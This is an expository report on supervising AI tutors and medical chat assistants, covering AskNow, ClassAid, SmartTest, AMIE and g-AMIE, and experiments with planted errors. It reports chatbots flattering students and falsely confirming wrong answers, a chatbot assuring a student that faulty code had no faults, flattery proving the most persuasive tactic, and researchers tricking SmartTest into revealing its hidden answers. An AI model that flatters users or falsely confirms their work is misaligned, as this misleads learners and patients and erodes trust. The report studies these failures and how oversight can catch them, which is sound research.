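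After the lectures, each instructor rated 100 randomly chosen answers from their own course for correctness on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were 4.88 in the introductory course, 4.79 in the intermediate one and 4.53 in the advanced one. These averages are high, but we can't tell from them how many answers were wrong. An average of 4.53 could mean that 47 answers scored 4 and the rest 5, or that about 12 scored 1 and the rest 5.

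Two instructors mentioned answers that were outdated or too detailed for the lecture. In one answer, AskNow recommended an old way to start a project in React, a popular programming library. Students are unlikely to catch an error like this because older web pages may well give the same advice.

AskNow gave students live help, but the instructors had little attention to spare while teaching and preferred to go through the questions after the lecture. Two of them also worried that students reading long AI answers would miss what the lecturer was saying.

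### ClassAid: changing how the AI helps

During a programming exercise, the students are busy and the teacher has more time to look at a screen. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClassAid*, describe a system for such lessons. Each student writes code beside a chat window with an AI assistant, and the teacher can switch the assistant between four modes, for one student or for everyone:

- heuristic mode, which gives hints and open questions,
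- technical mode, which explains the problem and supplies code to fix it,
- auto mode, in which the model chooses between these two based on the student's questions, errors and progress, and
- silent mode, which gives no help.

Except in silent mode, the assistant can also offer help unasked, for example after several failed attempts or four minutes without activity.

ClassAid's teacher dashboard has a card for each student with their scores and current mode. One chart shows how often each student asks for the answer outright and how often their questions show critical thinking, as classified by the model. Another sorts the whole class's coding errors by type and lists who made them. The teacher can click on a card to read that student's full conversation, including the AI's replies.

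The dashboard also raises an alert when the AI in auto mode has given three technical answers in a row, when a student has disliked three answers within a task, or when a student finishes a task in under three minutes. These alerts are meant to catch overreliance, dissatisfaction and shallow work. A student who believes a wrong explanation and keeps working would not trigger any of them.

Zhang and colleagues tried the system with 54 graduate students, who had 50 minutes to make two charts in Vega-Lite, a charting language few of them had used. An instructor and two teaching assistants watched the dashboard. They started everyone on hints and switched the class to auto mode when nobody had finished after ten minutes. Once half the class had completed the first task, they moved those still struggling to technical mode. Over the session, they changed the mode for the entire class eight times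 and for 22 students individually. They also opened the logs of 46 students, dealt with 12 of 15 alerts and helped five students in person.

One problem they found was that the instructor had not explained a Vega-Lite concept called "scheme". The dashboard showed the same error across the class, and she then explained the concept to everyone.

To judge the AI's accuracy, two instructors later rated replies to 274 of the students' questions, with one hint and one technical answer for each. One instructor rated 94.2% of these 548 replies as mostly correct, and the other 92.5%. They rated 1.8% and 1.5% as mostly incorrect and the rest as partly correct. (The paper also gives a figure of 94.71%, but this is how often the two raters agreed with each other.)

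Students received 1,107 AI messages during the lesson. If these were as accurate as the replies rated for accuracy, about 16 to 20 were mostly wrong and another 44 to 67 were partly wrong. Students pressed "dislike" 24 times and "like" 29 times, leaving about 95% of the messages without feedback. A teacher who relied on the "dislike" button to find errors would miss most of them, especially since some dislikes were probably for answers that were correct but unhelpful.

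The trial had no comparison class either, so it shows that three people could run such a lesson but not that students learned more from it. Eight other programming teachers who tried the dashboard were broadly positive. One pointed out that the dashboard identifies students who often ask for direct answers, but that the teacher still has to search their logs to see what they asked.

### How much one person could read in a class of 100

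The ClassAid students each received a message about every two and a half minutes. At that rate, a class of 100 would receive about 41 messages a minute. If each takes 15 seconds to review, as assumed earlier, then

reviewers needed = messages per minute × minutes per review = 41 × 0.25 ≈ 10.

One person who did nothing else could read about 200 of the 2,050 messages in a 50-minute lesson, so reading them all would take about ten people working without a break.

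Lectures produce fewer questions. AskNow's students asked an estimated four to seven questions each over two lectures, so 100 students would ask 200 to 350 per lecture. Reviewing the answers would take between 50 and 88 minutes, about as long as many lectures. A teaching assistant might nearly keep up, but someone also giving the lecture could not. Even the assistant would fall behind if a confusing explanation prompted a burst of questions.

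### What teachers can check before class

An experiment from autumn 2023 shows how preparation can make up for a weak model. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT, some with a specially prepared AI tutor, and some with only their books and notes. Both AI tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

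The researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times. It was right 51% of the time. It made reasoning errors in 42% of the attempts and arithmetic errors in 8%.

For the tutor version, teachers wrote out the solution to each problem, the mistakes pupils were likely to make and how to respond to them. The researchers put this into the model's hidden instructions. One problem asks for the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The instructions contain the answer, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, the four steps to reach it, and a warning to give any pupil who thinks the slope is 2. GPT-4 could then compare the pupil's work with a correct solution instead of having to solve the problem itself. Bastani and colleagues report that the tutor therefore rarely made mistakes. They don't give an error rate to compare with the plain chatbot's 51%,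 because the tutor was designed not to give answers away.

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without any help, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. The researchers think many pupils copied the chatbot's answers. Its errors were probably not the main reason for the poor exam results, because where its reasoning was often wrong, pupils did worse on the practice problem but not clearly worse on the matching exam question.

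Current models solve school mathematics far more reliably, so the 51% figure is out of date. But developers still supply the solutions in advance, as Eedi did for LearnLM.

Teachers can also limit a model to approved course files. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (Happe, Fuchß and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor that does this, using GPT-4o, in a German online programming course for pupils aged 14 to 16. The files have labelled sections for tasks, hints, explanations, common misconceptions and solutions, with a note instructing the model not to reveal the solutions. The model searches these files and is instructed to use nothing else.

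The researchers say this design "eliminates" hallucinations. Their evaluation does not support that claim, because it asked 13 students and teachers for their opinions of the tutor and did not test its accuracy. A model can still misread a correct file or apply the wrong part of it. The *EduWild* trial described earlier provides better evidence. Added instructions, including one to keep claims within the evidence, made incorrect content much rarer in that trial.

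The teacher's material needs checking too. The sample tutor instructions from the Turkish experiment introduce the problem about parallel lines as part of a lesson on conditional propositions, a different topic. This slip is probably harmless, but a wrong solution in the instructions could mislead every pupil who worked on the problem.

This preparation takes time. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom* (2026) describes seven American mathematics teachers who used ChatGPT to adapt word problems to their pupils' interests and kept having to fix the results. The work had not become quicker in three years, even with training.

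### What the logs of SmartTest showed after class

A chatbot can still make errors after careful preparation. *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All* (Alimardani and Jane, 2025) describes a test of SmartTest, a chatbot the researchers had built, in a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia. Students used it in five rounds during the second semester of 2023, and it ran on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers wrote the questions and model answers into its hidden instructions and sometimes revised these more than 20 times before a class.

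Students chatted with SmartTest for up to ten minutes during a tutorial. The researchers later read the recorded conversations and counted those in which SmartTest gave wrong information, confused the student or failed to properly correct a wrong or incomplete answer.

| Round | Type of question | Conversations | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal scenario | 39 | 17 (43.6%) |
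| 2 | Legal scenario | 43 | 23 (53.5%) |
| 3 | Legal scenario | 38 | 15 (39.5%) |
| 4 | Short answers | 26 | 7 (26.9%) |
| 5 | Answers of a few words | 32 | 2 (6.3%) |

These are shares of whole conversations, so they will look worse than the per-message rates for ClassAid even if the chatbots are equally accurate. The drop in the last two rounds probably came mostly from the simpler questions, though the researchers also improved the instructions as they went along.

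Many of the errors involved misplaced praise. After one correct answer, SmartTest congratulated the student and asked how much a guilty plea would reduce a sentence. The student typed "yay", apparently in response to the praise, and SmartTest replied "You're absolutely correct!"

Both errors in the last round occurred on a question with a two-part answer, "rehabilitation" and "specific deterrence". Two students answered "rehabilitation" and then "deterrence", and SmartTest accepted this without the word "specific". When other students began with "deterrence", it corrected them or told them to try again. The researchers had tested various replies before class, but none with the two parts in this order. Nobody can test every possible conversation in advance, but the logs record the ones students had.

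After each exercise, tutors showed the class the correct answers, which gave students a chance to correct what they had learned. But a student who had just read "Absolutely correct!" may not have paid much attention to the tutor's explanation, and the tutors did not yet know which conversations had gone wrong. The students took part anonymously, so the researchers could not easily contact the ones SmartTest had misled.

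Alimardani and Jane later replayed five of the unsatisfactory exchanges with six newer models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now old as well. Five of the six did better on average than the original, with GPT-4o scoring 2.0 points higher on a five-point scale, but none improved on all five exchanges. The test covered only exchanges that the 2023 model had handled badly, so it could not show whether the newer models made new mistakes elsewhere.

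The researchers also tricked SmartTest into listing all its questions and model answers, and did the same with the newer models. Teachers who put solutions into hidden instructions should assume that a determined student could read them.

### What a teacher can do during the lesson

A teacher can read a summary of students' questions during a planned break. If many students have asked about the same topic, it makes sense to explain it again to everyone. This also gives students who received a wrong AI answer a chance to notice the error, even if the teacher has not read any of the answers.

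Responding to alerts is harder for a teacher working alone. At the rate in the ClassAid trial, a class of 100 would produce about 28 alerts in 50 minutes, or one every 1.8 minutes. Three staff might cope with that, but one teacher would have to ignore some. Alerts about students' behaviour also don't replace checking the AI's answers.

For that, the teacher can read a random sample. If a share *p* of all answers is wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer among *n* is

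chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A teacher who spends 15 seconds on each answer can read a sample of 20 in five minutes. If 2% of answers are wrong, the chance that the sample includes a wrong answer is 33%. If a fault affects 20% of answers, perhaps because the speech recognition keeps mishearing a key term, the chance of including an affected answer is 99%. The teacher still has to recognise the error, but a small sample is a reasonable way to look for faults that affect many students.

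When the teacher finds such a fault, correcting it aloud is the fastest way to reach everyone. The correction should mention both the wrong answer and the right one, so that students who saw the error know the correction is meant for them. The teacher might say, "If the chatbot accepted 'deterrence', that was incomplete. The answer is 'specific deterrence'." With a system like ClassAid, the teacher could also switch the whole class to silent mode while explaining.

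An error that only one student sees will usually go unnoticed until someone reads the logs. If the logs include names, as ClassAid's do, the teacher can then correct the error with the student in person, but some students ask questions only because they can do so anonymously. A system could let the teacher send a correction to the chat where the error occurred without revealing whose chat it is.

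## Doctors supervising medical chats: the AMIE studies

A teacher can usually correct a wrong hint in the next lesson, but a patient who reads wrong medical advice may take the wrong medicine that evening or stay at home when they need a hospital. Google has tried two ways of supervising AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its research system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. At a clinic in Boston, a physician watched every chat live. In a separate test with actors playing patients, a version called g-AMIE conducted the interviews but withheld its advice until a physician had revised and approved it.

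### Live watching at a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE between April and November 2025, before an urgent care visit at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Urgent care at this clinic means an appointment for a new, non-emergency complaint. Each patient logged in remotely up to five days before the visit and answered AMIE's questions about their symptoms and medical history. AMIE then summarised the answers so the patient could correct them, and presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. If the patient asked, it also suggested next steps.

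The patient shared their screen over a video call, and a supervisor followed the chat from the other end with camera and microphone off. Seven physicians certified in internal medicine shared this job. The researchers trained them to stop a chat in any of four situations:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else,
- significant emotional distress related to the AI,
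- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement, or
- a request from the patient to end the session.

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call, and had to address any worries, clarify information and correct any errors or hallucinations. A false statement the supervisor noticed could therefore mislead the patient only until the call ended, so the supervisor could let a small slip pass without interrupting. The SmartTest researchers, by contrast, found their chatbot's errors only after the anonymous students had left.

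The study began with ten pilot patients. As planned, the researchers then paused recruitment until hospital staff had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to see whether the supervision worked. They resumed without changing the protocol.

### What the supervisors noticed

No supervisor stopped a chat. Supervisors spoke to patients three times, either during the chat or at its end. One ruled out a possible emergency by asking about symptoms. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that an operation was still to come when the patient had already had it. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to "as many as six" chats, a higher count that may come from a later version of the results.

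The patient could have spotted the wrong date without help. AMIE's first model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was trained on data up to January 2025, and a model that isn't given today's date can easily misdate a more recent event. The other two remarks filled gaps in what AMIE had asked or explained. Gaps are harder to spot because every sentence on the screen can be correct while the most important question is missing, and it takes clinical training to notice that.

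Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians read the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion had been right for 55 of the 98 patients who kept their appointment, and its full list had included the diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88. The other ten patients had read a list that did not include their condition. No supervisor watching the chat could have known for certain that it was missing, because nearly half of all the final diagnoses relied on a laboratory test, scan or other investigation.

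The visit itself was a further check. The doctor who saw the patient was never the supervisor, and received the transcript and a summary beforehand. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors said they had had no chance to review this material, so some patients arrived with a list of possible diagnoses that their doctor had not seen.

Physicians who had not supervised the chat later rated each transcript. They judged AMIE's explanations accurate in all 95 conversations where they could rate accuracy. But each score is the median of three ratings, so an error that only one physician noticed would not show up in it.

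### What zero stops in 100 chats can show

Zero stops is a good result, but 100 chats are too few to show that stops would be very rare in regular use. If a share *p* of all chats needs stopping, the chance of no stops in *n* chats is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, as with the teacher's random sample in the previous section. With 100 chats, this chance is 37% if *p* is 1%, 13% if *p* is 2% and just under 5% if *p* is 3%. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Solving for it gives

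*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 2.95%.

The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which 3 ÷ *n* approximates well unless *n* is small.

| Chats without a stop | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If all those patients had chatted with AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant about 43 stops.

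The limit for 50 chats matters because AMIE's underlying model changed halfway through the study. After 50 encounters, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because a shortage of computing power had slowed AMIE's replies. They expected only a minimal loss of quality. But each model was used in only about 50 chats, so the limit for either one alone is 5.8%.

The calculation also assumes that supervisors stopped every chat that needed stopping. If they recognised only half of those chats, the limit for 100 chats doubles to about 6%. The number of stops depends heavily on what each physician regards as potential for clinical harm. The supervisor who asked about emergency symptoms did not record a stop, but a stricter colleague might have.

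In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), two of the Google researchers, call the absence of stops evidence of AMIE's "conversational safety". It is evidence of safety for patients like those in the study, but the researchers had selected these patients carefully.

### Patients whom the study left out

Patients could take part only if the clinic's triage staff judged that they did not need emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients, because of the hospital's research rules, and anyone with a mental health complaint, because the researchers had not validated AMIE for such complaints even in simulations. Participants had to be existing patients of the clinic with English as their primary language.

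A wrong answer would be especially dangerous in an emergency or a mental health crisis. None of the participants went on to emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises an emergency in a conversation with a real patient.

Two of the 114 encounters that patients started (1.8%) involved patients whom the study meant to exclude. One chat concerned a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. Screening missed them because the patients wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their records. The researchers counted both as exclusions, not as safety stops. Such patients would also reach an assistant in regular use, however carefully staff screened them, so it would need a way to hand them over to a person.

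Participants also knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged some of them from challenging AMIE, for example with claims they had found on the internet. Such claims can make a language model's answers worse.

### The work of watching

Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews afterwards. They mostly observed once a chat was under way. They found AMIE thorough and good at steering an unfocused story back to the important details, and compared it to a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. They worried that with other patients AMIE might, for instance, misjudge an urgent case or encourage someone's anxiety about their health.

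Much of the effort went into getting patients connected. Logins, microphone permissions and screen sharing caused trouble, and some patients needed the supervisor's help before they could begin. Older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly or had many medicines to list. About 7% of enrolled patients could not finish because of device problems.

The supervision itself caused some of these problems. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer for the screen sharing, which excluded people who only had a phone. A simpler way for the supervisor to see the chat, such as a copy on the clinic's own screen, would remove this barrier.

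The seven physicians shared 100 chats, about 14 each, so automation bias had little time to develop. A supervisor who supervised chats every day for a year might well miss more.

Watching chats live also saves no physician time. The supervisor is busy during the set-up, the chat and the debrief, and another doctor still has to see the patient. If these three steps took 30 minutes in total, one physician could supervise at most 16 patients in an eight-hour day, and covering all 1,452 urgent care visits would have taken 726 hours.

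Brodeur and colleagues call their arrangement "resource intensive" but suggest it can serve as a gold standard for safety oversight. That is reasonable for an early trial, whose main purpose is to find out what goes wrong. They expect further supervised studies to show which cases AI could manage with a physician less closely involved.

AMIE's confidence would be a poor guide for choosing those cases. AMIE assigned a probability to each diagnosis, and these figures rose during the chat whether or not its leading diagnosis was right. Calling a physician only when AMIE's confidence was low would have missed many of the chats in which it was wrong.

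### g-AMIE: the advice waits for a physician

g-AMIE does away with the need to watch. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, divide the consultation into an interview, which the AI conducts alone, and medical advice, which a physician must approve. They define individualised medical advice as a diagnosis for this particular patient or a recommendation for their care, such as a test, a drug or a change in lifestyle. During the interview, g-AMIE may give neither.

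A separate guardrail checks every reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, because instructing the model not to give any is not enough. Worried patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful tends to answer. The guardrail uses the same model as the rest of g-AMIE, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but has its own instructions, which contain the definition of medical advice and 11 labelled examples. If it detects advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts so that the patient does not wait too long.

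To test whether the model could recognise advice, the researchers had three medical students label 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations. The model matched the final labels about 96% of the time. The students had agreed with each other only 80% of the time, so the line between advice and other replies is unclear even to people with medical training. One borderline reply in the later test suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of their blood pressure.

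After the interview, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard format that doctors use to hand over a case. It has four parts:

- subjective, the patient's own account,
- objective, any measurements such as temperature or test results,
- assessment, the possible diagnoses and the reasons for them, and
- plan, the proposed next steps.

g-AMIE also drafts a message that explains the assessment and plan to the patient. The physician reviews everything on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with the help of ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

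A physician supervising g-AMIE approves one message per patient and can choose when to do it, whereas Eedi's tutors had to review about eight drafts per session while the pupil waited.

### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE by having actors play patients in 60 written scenarios over text chat. For each scenario, the actor had three consultations: one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, two professions that often work under a physician's supervision. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice during the interview and write a note and a message afterwards.

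Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They were told to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview kept free of individualised advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
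| Correct condition listed first (judged by an AI rater) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favourable rating for the overall result after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The raters found no g-AMIE interview that definitely contained individualised advice, but they judged that 10% were unclear or probably contained it. Zero in 60 is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.9%, by the formula used for the Boston chats. Only one physician rated each interview for individualised advice.

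The comparison is weak evidence that g-AMIE is better than human clinicians. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and physicians in particular are used to giving advice during a consultation. Stutz and Harris (2025), who were on the research team, write in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the test probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, which funded the study.

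g-AMIE's notes sometimes contained false details, at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 21% for the physicians' notes and 14.3% for those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One g-AMIE note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. That argument may look sound to a physician who reads only the note. The mistake is visible only in the transcript, so a reviewer who skips the transcript to save time gives up the best chance of finding it.

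Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. At that rate, a physician could review five cases in the time of three consultations. But in 4 of the 60 cases, the reviewer did not approve the message. If each of those patients then needs a full consultation,

average physician time = 0.6 + 4/60 ≈ 0.67 of a consultation,

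and the saving falls to about a third. These are rough figures, because they compare two separate studies.

Reviewers took slightly longer with g-AMIE's notes than with the human clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote much more. In interviews, they described the editing as mentally demanding. They wanted bullet points instead of long paragraphs. They were also writing for several readers at once, including the patient, other clinicians and billing staff.

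### Whether the physicians' edits helped

Across all three groups, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections. Unlike the Eedi researchers, Vedadi and colleagues had independent experts rate the documents before and after editing, so the ratings can show whether the edits improved them.

Reviewers' edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses improved their quality in 4 of the 60 cases, reduced it in 13 and made no difference in 43. The raters also thought the reviewer had edited the patient message inappropriately in 43.3% of cases.

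Several things may have made the edits look worse than they were. g-AMIE's diagnoses were rated highly before editing, so their ratings had more room to fall than to rise. Reviewers often shortened the notes by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the raters may have preferred the fuller version. Two competent physicians can also disagree. The edits did improve follow-up recommendations, and the researchers report that reviewers consistently corrected false details.

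Even so, approval by a qualified person does not guarantee a better answer. Supervisors can make good answers worse, which the first section's formula for wrong answers left standing does not count. When the drafts are already good, this harm can outweigh the benefit of the errors supervisors catch. Training might reduce it, since these reviewers had received only general instructions. Experiments with planted errors test the opposite failure, in which doctors accept wrong AI advice.

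### What a delay can cost

One of the 60 scenarios shows the main danger of making patients wait. An actor played Amy, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain. Near the end of the interview, she said she had vomited twice in the past week and the vomit seemed to contain coffee grounds, a typical sign of bleeding in the stomach or nearby. g-AMIE told her that this could be "a sign of something significant" and asked whether she had other questions. It ended the chat without telling her when to go to hospital.

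The message g-AMIE drafted for Amy recommended an urgent examination of her stomach with a camera, but it did not explain what to do if she got worse before then. The reviewing physician added that she should go to her local hospital if the vomiting returned before anyone had seen her, especially if she noticed blood or had severe pain.

The edit was good, but a real patient might have started bleeding again while the message waited for approval. A live supervisor could have warned her before she left the call, as one of the Boston supervisors did by explaining when to seek emergency care. g-AMIE's guardrail makes the problem worse, because g-AMIE must withhold recommendations for care, and telling Amy to go to hospital is arguably one. An assistant like this needs an exception for emergencies, or an alarm that brings in a physician immediately.

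The reviewers could only send a message or request a follow-up, and in interviews they asked for more options, including calling the patient themselves or arranging an ambulance.

### The two arrangements side by side

| | AMIE with live watching | g-AMIE with delayed approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient hears at once | Questions, a summary, possible diagnoses and, on request, next steps | Questions and a summary |
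| What waits | The doctor's own diagnosis and treatment, for up to five days | All diagnoses and advice, until a physician approves them |
| When a physician can correct an error | During the chat or in the debrief | Before the patient receives the message |
| Who is responsible | The supervisor for safety during the chat, and the treating doctor for diagnosis and treatment | The reviewing physician for diagnosis and treatment |
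| Physician time | The whole chat, set-up and debrief, plus the visit | About 60% of a text consultation, plus any follow-up |
| Test | 100 real patients | 60 scenarios with actors |

A patient in the Boston study could read a wrong diagnosis before anyone could correct it. With g-AMIE, this should almost never happen, because the patient sees no diagnosis until a physician has approved it. But the physician joins too late to change the interview. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs the scenario writers considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% in the two human groups. Even a good doctor would not ask about all of them, but if g-AMIE leaves out one that matters, the reviewer can only request a follow-up, while a live supervisor can ask about it immediately.

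Responsibility is simpler with g-AMIE because one physician reads the whole case and signs off on the advice. That physician also has a better chance to check it than a busy Eedi tutor does, as long as the clinic does not set a quota that forces them to skim. In Boston, the supervisor and the treating doctor shared responsibility, and a treating doctor who had not read the transcript could not correct what AMIE had told the patient.

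For a first trial with real patients, having a physician watch live is safer than delayed approval, because the physician can react to unforeseen problems. Live watching is too expensive for a whole clinic, where delayed approval is more realistic, provided that something else catches emergencies during the interview. Nobody has yet shown that g-AMIE saves time or avoids harm with real patients.

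### Patient-facing assistants in use

Companies that already offer medical chatbots have chosen a variety of arrangements. The two AMIE papers describe several:

- Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, answers patients directly, and a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes. The physician can edit replies or take over the conversation.
- K Health's chatbot interviews the patient and proposes diagnoses and treatments. A clinician then reviews the transcript and deals with the patient, and only a physician can approve a prescription.
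- Hippocratic AI limits its assistants to low-risk tasks such as reminding patients to take their medicine. Software monitors the conversations for safety, and the assistants can hand over to nurses.
- Therabot, a mental health chatbot, went through a trial in which staff monitored all its responses and contacted patients if a response was inappropriate or someone seemed to be in danger.

Mo comes closest to the live monitoring in Boston, but 15 minutes is long enough for a patient to act on a reply before the physician has rated it. K Health's approach resembles g-AMIE's, but K Health's clinician deals with the patient directly, which avoids the narrow choice that frustrated g-AMIE's reviewers.

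AMIE remains a research system, and Google says it needs more research before it can be used responsibly in clinics. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced a larger test of conversational AI with Included Health, an American online care provider (*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). The study is now under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. Random assignment could show whether patients do better with the AI than without it, which the Boston study could not show because all its patients used AMIE.

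Included Health also has an AI assistant that guides patients, and published a safety blueprint for it in the journal NEJM Catalyst in July 2026. The company describes the assistant as "clinically governed", which could mean that a clinician approves each answer, watches for alarms or reads a sample of conversations every month. These arrangements give a patient who receives a wrong answer very different chances of hearing a correction in time.

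## Whether people notice wrong answers: experiments with planted errors

The Eedi researchers could count only the errors that tutors had already changed, and nobody knows how many chats the Boston physicians should have stopped. Researchers can solve this problem by planting false statements in some of an assistant's answers. They then know where the errors are and can count how many of them people miss. The participants in most of these experiments are learners or doctors who use the AI for themselves. None of them approves messages for someone else, so the results are indirect evidence about supervisors.

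### Learners with a textbook and a report button

The 15% detection rate in the first section comes from an experiment by Li, Song and colleagues (2025), *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, placed it in a Coursera-style online course, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help. They had the textbook, search engines and bonus mentioned earlier, and could report a problem using a button under every reply.

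These learners had more reason to check than most people who use a chatbot, but they still did much worse when it made errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for learners whose chatbot made no errors.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the true detection rate could be above 15%. It is unlikely to be much higher, because learners who noticed the errors would probably have done better on the problems. The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in scores.

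Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors. Errors lowered scores most among women and among learners who knew less about statistics beforehand. Learners who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its errors.

### Why a beginner's own check fails

Many learners compared the chatbot's answer with what they already knew and looked further only if the two conflicted. This works well for experts but can fail for beginners. Suppose a chatbot gives the common misreading that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the result is due to luck. A beginner who has never heard of p-values finds no conflict and does not look further. One who already believes the misreading feels confirmed, and may even reject a correct explanation later. Other learners in the study did not check at all, because they were new to the topic and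 assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three things that studies often mix up: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it successfully, and whether they then stop relying on it. As a simple calculation,

share of errors corrected = share doubted × share of those checked successfully × share of those acted on.

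If learners doubted 30% of the wrong answers, found the error in half of those and always acted on it, they would correct 15% of the wrong answers. A better textbook would help only with the answers they doubted.

Even clear evidence of an error does not always make people doubt an AI's answer enough. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), researchers gave students a task designed to make GPT-3.5, now a very old model, produce wrong answers. After several failed attempts, the chatbot told one student that the faulty code in the exercise had no faults. The student concluded that the researchers had set an impossible task as a trick, and ended the session. The chatbot assured another student that a solution would work after the test software had shown that it didn't.

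In their 2026 follow-up, Li and colleagues tried two changes to the chatbot. One of them, shortening its answers, made learners better at detecting logical fallacies, probably because a faulty step is easier to see in a short argument. Shorter answers did not make learners consult other resources more often, so they may do little to help learners notice plausible false claims.

The other change made the chatbot express uncertainty in every answer. Learners then adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. When every answer carries the same warning, learners cannot tell from it which answers to doubt, and those who discount every answer lose the benefit of the correct ones. Li suggests that teachers introduce a chatbot later in a course, when students know enough to judge its answers.

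### Learning whether to trust an assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people catch on to a bad assistant after a while. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, facts and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first two experiments, the advisor was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still trusted it.

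When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48% of the time. The researchers conclude that an assistant's record made no difference unless people could see it.

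The questions were hard. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, about as many as by guessing, so it is not surprising that people gave way. Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

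This is a problem for live oversight because supervisors rarely find out about their own mistakes. When a tutor approves a false explanation, the pupil thanks the AI and moves on, just as they would after a correct one.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Expert knowledge should make errors easier to spot. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

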